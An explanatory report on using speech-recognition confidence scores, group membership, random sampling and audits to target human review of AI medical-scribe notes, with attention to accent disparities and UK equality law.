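Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested how well confidence scores flag errors in nine recognisers, including Whisper and those of Amazon and Google, using 90 three-minute English recordings. Depending on the recogniser, between 41% and 55% of the flagged words were real errors, and the flags caught between 36% and 64% of all errors. These figures probably overstate how well flagging would work in practice, because the researchers used whichever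 threshold worked best for each transcript, which a hospital could do only if it already knew where the errors were. The best threshold also varied from 0.55 for one recogniser to 0.94 for another, so a hospital that changed vendors would have to choose a new one.

The confidence scores did better at ranking whole recordings. For every recogniser, transcripts with a lower average score tended to have a higher word error rate, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.88. A hospital might therefore find the scores more useful for choosing which recordings to review than for highlighting words.

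Words that the software leaves out have no score, so the researchers had to exclude from the evaluation the 7,489 words that the recognisers dropped in these tests. If the software drops the "not" from "I have not had the pain since last Monday", every remaining word in the transcript could have a high score.

The researchers also asked 36 native German speakers to correct transcripts while the audio played once. Participants cut the word error rate by 47% with no underlining, 48% when the software underlined about 4% of the words, and 45% when it underlined more. The differences could be due to chance. When about 4% of the words were underlined, participants were more likely to fix underlined errors, so they probably overlooked more of the errors that weren't.

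Another way of using the confidence scores worked better. Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) had a computer voice read transcripts back to people, who listened for mistakes. Listeners judged the transcripts correctly 85% of the time when the voice slowed down only for low-confidence results, and 76% of the time when it slowed down for everything. Slowing down selectively added only about 7% to the reviewing time. It may have helped because it warned listeners about a whole sentence and left them to find the error. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024), which describes the same research, reports that all the participants were sighted native English speakers.

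### Confidence in unfamiliar speech

Confidence scores are most useful if they fall whenever the software has trouble, but some evidence suggests they don't fall far enough. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) added noise to 400 recorded sentences and transcribed them with a medium-sized version of Whisper. Its scores were reasonably accurate in clean audio and moderate noise. When the noise was much louder than the voice, between 10% and 20% of the tokens were wrong but still scored at least 0.7. A small add-on model that lowered suspicious scores cut the average share of these errors in heavy noise from 11.1% to 6.6%.

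Unfamiliar recordings cause a similar problem. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) tested a recogniser on recordings unlike those it had learned from. In the worst band of confidence scores, the gap between confidence and accuracy for words was 47 percentage points. The largest gap fell to 12 points after the researchers trained a separate confidence model on 20,000 recordings from the same collection, without changing the recogniser. A vendor could probably do the same for an accent if it had enough checked recordings of it.

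Confidence scores can also shift for reasons unrelated to accent. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), they varied with the speaker's emotion, the length of the utterance and the recogniser. Soniox, which sells a recogniser, warns in *Confidence scores in speech recognition* that software can replace a rare name with a common word and still give that word a high score. The company recommends comparing scores only within one transcript from one system, which wouldn't help a hospital choose between two patients' recordings.

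None of these experiments compared accents. Researchers don't seem to have published the most important figure here, the share of errors that confidence scores catch for each group of speakers.

A second recogniser can help identify which recordings need review without relying on confidence scores. In *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) transcribed speech from Dutch and English children with two versions of Whisper. In conversations, they accepted a sentence without human checking only if both transcripts matched and GPT-5 did not flag the text as odd. This cleared 40.5% of the Dutch sentences and 21.0% of the English ones, and no more than 2.6% of the cleared sentences contained an error. Between a quarter and a half of all sentences contained an error before filtering.

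That would save a lot of work, but it could be less effective for dialect speakers. GPT-5's instructions were to look for repeated words and "strange words that do not fit", so it might reject an accurate transcript of "he be coughing" and accept a fluent mistake that both versions of Whisper made.

### How confidence can widen a gap

Suppose the clinic now sends every low-confidence note to a reviewer, who corrects all the errors in the notes she checks. The flags catch 32 of the 40 errors in group A's notes but only 12 of the 30 in group B's:

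| Group | Notes | Errors before | Errors flagged | Errors left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 5% → 1% |
| B | 200 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 15% → 9% |

Review leaves both groups better off and narrows the gap between their error rates from 10 points to 8, but the ratio between the rates rises from 3 to 9. The flags would be worse for equality if a manager saw errors fall from 70 to 26 and decided that the clinic needed no other checks.

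This happens whenever the flags catch a smaller share of group B's errors. They might, because the software can give high confidence scores to its errors on an unfamiliar accent. If a man's "caught" sounds exactly like the "cot" in the training recordings, nothing in the sound would lower the recogniser's score for "cot".

The best evidence that this can happen comes from outside speech. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied models that make a prediction only when their confidence is above a threshold and leave the rest to people. They used five datasets: photos labelled by hair colour, bird images, chest X-rays, online comments and sentence pairs. In all five, raising the threshold improved average accuracy on the cases the models still decided. Accuracy for the worst-served group fell on the hair-colour photos,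 rose slowly on the sentence pairs, and went up and down on the other three.

The worst-served group improved more slowly than the next worst, so the gap between them widened. When the sentence-pair model kept only half of its cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. The worst-served group's error rate went from about 1.5 times the other group's to 5 times.

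Raising the threshold might have widened the gap only because some groups were harder to classify. To check, the researchers compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same number of right and wrong predictions but spread its abstentions evenly, without regard to group. The worst-served groups did substantially better with the hypothetical model, so the real confidence scores favoured the groups that already did well.

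The chest X-rays show why. The models had to detect fluid around the lungs, and patients with that condition often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then be confident that an untreated patient is healthy because there is no tube. Raising the threshold helped all the groups when the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, which required knowing people's groups during training.

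These results may not apply directly to a clinic. Jones and colleagues didn't test speech. They chose datasets in which models were already known to rely on misleading cues, so the problem may be milder elsewhere. They also measured accuracy only on the cases the model kept. If a clinic's software sent most of group B's notes to a reviewer, errors in the few notes it kept would matter less.

Some evidence suggests the opposite. Dheram and colleagues began their search for neighbourhoods that Amazon's voice assistant served badly with confidence scores, because these don't require anyone to transcribe recordings. The average score in the neighbourhoods they chose was 11.7% below the overall average, and the error rates there were higher. A single confidence threshold would therefore have flagged more of those customers' recordings for review. But choosing neighbourhoods by their confidence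 scores would have missed any where the software made errors with high confidence.

*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how students will answer questions. The models abstained on 19–22% of cases for every gender, but the rate rose with age, from 15–18% for the younger year groups to 22–29% for the older ones. Equal abstention rates suggest that groups face similar delay and inconvenience, but they don't show that the models abstained on an equal share of each group's errors.

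A clinic could set a different threshold for each group. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) describes a method that works with an existing model and lets the operator choose what share of each group's cases people handle. The method requires knowing everyone's group and assumes that the people who take over are accurate and fair. Court reporters' trouble with African American English gives reason to doubt that assumption. Setting thresholds for broad groups can also fail smaller ones, a common weakness of such methods according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026).

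### Combining confidence with group

The clinic doesn't have to choose between the signals. Suppose half of the flagged notes contain an error, so that checking all of them takes 88 of its 200 reviews. It could spend the other 112 on group B's remaining notes:

| Use of reviews | Errors left in A | Errors left in B | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 notes at random | 32 (4.0%) | 24 (12.0%) | 56 |
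| All of group B's notes | 40 (5.0%) | 0 | 40 |
| 88 flagged notes only | 8 (1.0%) | 18 (9.0%) | 26 |
| 88 flagged notes, then 112 others from group B | 8 (1.0%) | 6.5 (3.3%) | 14.5 |

The combination does best because the flags find most of group A's errors with few checks, and group membership then shows where the remaining errors are more likely to be. One of group B's unflagged notes is about nine times as likely to contain an error as one of group A's. These figures are invented, and if the flags did no better than chance, the clinic would be better off checking all of group B's notes.

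### Withholding and flagging under UK law

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that a clinic that uses the same threshold for everyone could still be discriminating under UK law. They compare two ways of handling an uncertain prediction. The software can withhold it, so that a person decides without help, or show it with a warning. With an AI scribe, the doctor would either get no draft and write the note herself, or get the draft with a flag.

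Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Accent isn't a protected characteristic, but race and disability are, and both can affect how someone speaks. Sargeant and colleagues think withholding uncertain predictions could meet this test, because it sends some groups into a slower, less consistent process more often. The organisation would then have to show that the rule was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing errors. That would be difficult if a less harmful alternative existed. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the scores, setting thresholds by group, or showing the prediction with a warning.

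They conclude that flagging is legally safer than withholding, because everyone goes through the same process and the decision-maker loses no information. They don't claim that flagging is always lawful or that it leads to better decisions. In their loan example, the software predicts with low confidence that the applicant will repay, and the lender sees the warning and refuses the loan. They cite research in which most human overrides either were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage.

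A flag on a transcript carries a similar risk, because a recruiter who sees that the software had trouble with an applicant's answers might prefer someone else. It would be safer to show the flag to a person whose only job is to correct the transcript, and to give the recruiter the corrected version.

Sargeant and colleagues analysed lending and reoffending scores, so their conclusions apply only indirectly to speech. The argument also applies to review, since a flagged note might reach a specialist days later than an unflagged one. The delay would be easier to justify if the clinic could show that the checks found errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) raises the more cynical possibility that institutions could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people they would rather not serve.

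Choosing notes by ethnicity could be legally riskier than using a threshold. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. With narrow exceptions, the law allows no justification for it, even if the motive is good. Extra checks are meant to help group B, but a patient in group A could argue that she missed out on them, and a patient in group B could argue that he had to wait longer because of them. A clinic should take legal advice before choosing notes this way.

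Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality before they buy a system. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The ruling did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues think a public body should ask its supplier whether the software's confidence is equally reliable for each group. An NHS trust buying a scribe could put that question in its tender.

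### Asking speakers instead of guessing

A clinic that uses group membership to choose which recordings to review has to know which group each speaker belongs to. Software can guess a speaker's accent from the recording, so the clinic can cover everyone without asking. But the guesses can be poor, and they are sometimes worst for the speakers the clinic is trying to find.

In a small example from the dictation tests in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, an accent classifier labelled each four-second stretch of speech by a reader who was deliberately mixing accents. Its label changed from one stretch to the next 28% of the time, compared with 4% for speakers who each kept to one accent. When the reader whispered, the classifier labelled 98% of the speech as American. It might therefore put a patient too ill to speak up in the group that needs the fewest checks.

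Automatic language detection is also unreliable. Feng and colleagues ran the small version of Whisper on 1,000 English recordings per accent. It identified the language as English for 98.5% of the American recordings, 75.2% of the Singaporean, 74.5% of the Filipino and 61.4% of the Malaysian. At that rate, a clinic that assigned reviewers by detected language would send almost four in ten Malaysian English recordings to someone expecting a different language.

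Inferring ethnicity also creates sensitive information that the patient never chose to give. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026), a study of official documents on AI scribes, reports a warning from Ontario's privacy commissioner that it may be "virtually impossible" to make voice recordings anonymous, because software can infer both identity and personal traits from them.

Asking patients is more respectful and, for language, probably more accurate. Many clinics already record whether a patient needs an interpreter. But first language alone can miss the people who get the most errors, as it would have missed the Black native English speakers in Fair-speech. A clinic could ask every patient whether phones and voice assistants often misunderstand them. Judging by the interviews in four American regions, many speakers of underrepresented dialects would say yes, and the question doesn't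 require anyone to state their ethnicity. Nobody seems to have tested how well the answers predict errors, though a clinic could find out from its own reviews.

### Drug names, numbers and denials

Reviewers can also choose passages by what they contain, because errors are more common in some parts of a note than in others. In the notes that Fox and colleagues checked, the confirmed failures were concentrated in allergy and medication information, invented details of the patient's identity, and physical examinations that never took place.

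This signal's main advantage is that it can make each check much shorter. If a product lets the reviewer click on a line and hear the original audio, she might need ten seconds for each drug, dose or allergy. At six such items per note, each note would take about a minute, and she could cover all 1,000 of the clinic's notes in 17 hours, about half the time needed to replay 200 full recordings.

Short checks of the medical terms in every note would also help the speakers whose terms the software gets wrong most often, such as the Nigerians in the simulated consultations. The checks would reveal more errors in these speakers' notes, and no one would have to sort speakers into groups.

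However, the reviewer can search only for what the software wrote. If it turned "seizure" into "see you soon", a search for medical terms won't find the passage. If it dropped the word "not", a search for negations won't either. These complete failures were more common for the Nigerian speakers, so the search would miss more of their errors. Reviewers could partly avoid the problem by starting from lists that don't depend on the transcript. They could check that the note mentions each drug on the patient's existing medication list, and replay the doctor's question about each important symptom to hear whether the patient said yes or no.

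### Why some reviews have to be random

If the clinic checked only flagged notes, it would find 32 errors in group A's notes and 12 in group B's. Dividing by each group's total number of notes gives error rates of 4% and 6%, a ratio of 1.5. The real rates are 5% and 15%, a ratio of 3. The clinic would underestimate the disparity because the flags miss most of group B's errors.

Random checks of unflagged notes correct this. Suppose the reviewer draws 50 of group B's 176 unflagged notes at random and finds five errors. At that rate, all the unflagged notes would contain about 18 errors (5 × 176 ÷ 50). Adding the 12 errors found in flagged notes gives about 30 errors in 200 notes, or 15%. The clinic also learns that its flags catch only about 40% of group B's errors, which it needs to know before relying on them.

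A month's sample gives only a rough estimate. Group A's unflagged notes contain so few errors that more than half of all samples of 50 would contain none. The clinic would need to combine several months of samples and draw each one before the scribe deletes the audio. It could still delete the rest of the audio on the usual schedule.

### Moving the checks as results come in

The clinic also has to decide how many random checks each group should get, before it knows how often errors occur. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study this problem for companies that use AI to predict survey answers and similar data. They start from a classic rule in statistics, which gives each task a share of the human checks in proportion to

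√(importance × difficulty ÷ cost of one check)

Difficulty is how much the true answers still vary after accounting for the AI's predictions. If the clinic has no useful predictions, the difficulty for a group with error rate *p* is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for group A and 0.1275 for group B. The square roots are about 0.22 and 0.36, so if both groups' rates matter equally, about 62% of the random checks should go to group B.

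The difficulty of each task isn't known beforehand, so the method has to estimate it along the way. It starts with a few checks of each task and calculates a range of plausible values for its difficulty. It then uses the top of that range to decide where the next check would improve the estimates most. After each result, it updates the range and chooses again.

Using the top of the range protects against misleading early results. If group B's true error rate is 15%, there is about a 20% chance that the first ten notes checked contain no errors. A rule based only on the results so far might then stop checking group B. Under Ye and colleagues' method, ten notes are too few to rule out a high difficulty, so checks of group B would continue.

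In simulations with 2,000 human checks, the method's score for expected error was 3.4% worse than that of a perfect division of the checks, while the score for even shares was 36.4% worse. To match the accuracy of even shares, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer checks in the simulations and up to 4.5% fewer on a real survey with 68 questions. The researchers haven't tested it on speech. A small clinic with two groups would probably lose little by fixing the shares and revising them every few months. The method is more promising for a vendor that monitors dozens of accents.

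The method is also designed to measure error rates accurately, not to correct as many errors as possible. The clinic should budget separately for these checks, because how it divides the remaining reviews depends on what it thinks is fair.

### Continuing audits with results by group

A single audit before purchase can go out of date. Atiku describes tests in which an NHS centre in south-west England found that suppliers' accuracy was "not consistent over time" because the companies regularly update their software. An update could improve the notes for most patients but make them worse for some.

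Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, propose auditing AI scribes the way regulators monitor medical devices after they go on sale. The audits would use medical recordings that represent real patients and clinicians, including people with speech disorders, and several measures besides word error rate. They would also include studies of what doctors and patients need from the software.

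Maxim Topaz told Shryock that medical practices should do their own audits without waiting for vendors. A practice would compare a varied sample of AI notes with what people said and track accuracy by patients' demographics. It would also give clinicians a simple way to flag errors and look for patterns in who is affected. Dai and colleagues also see clinicians' comments as useful for monitoring, but so few doctors send comments that these can only supplement a sample.

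Vendors could make audits much easier. Misrai and colleagues want scribes to timestamp each turn in the conversation, label who is speaking and report their word error rates. With timestamps, a reviewer can find the audio for a line in seconds.

Auditors also have to keep their standard fixed. Fox and colleagues found that, with identical strict instructions, one AI model flagged errors in 27.8% of a sample of notes and a model from another company flagged errors in 54.8%. If a hospital used one model to check the notes of English-speaking patients and the other to check those of patients with interpreters, it would find a twofold difference even if the notes were equally good. The same could happen if it changed models between quarters.

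Official guidance doesn't specify what should happen when an audit finds a disparity. Atiku analysed 74 documents from regulators, governments and health systems, 13 of them directly about AI scribes. Several say organisations should consider accents or monitor results for different groups, and NHS England also asks them to watch for groups who hesitate to seek care because of the software. None says how large a performance gap should lead a hospital to pause or restrict use.

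A hospital that sets its own limit should allow for chance. Suppose it checks 50 of a group's notes each month and investigates if at least 10% contain an error. If the true rate stays at 5%, the hospital still has about a 10% chance of a false alarm each month and a 73% chance of at least one in a year. Combining three months of checks would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 1% per quarter, but the hospital could then take three months to notice that an update had made a group's notes worse.
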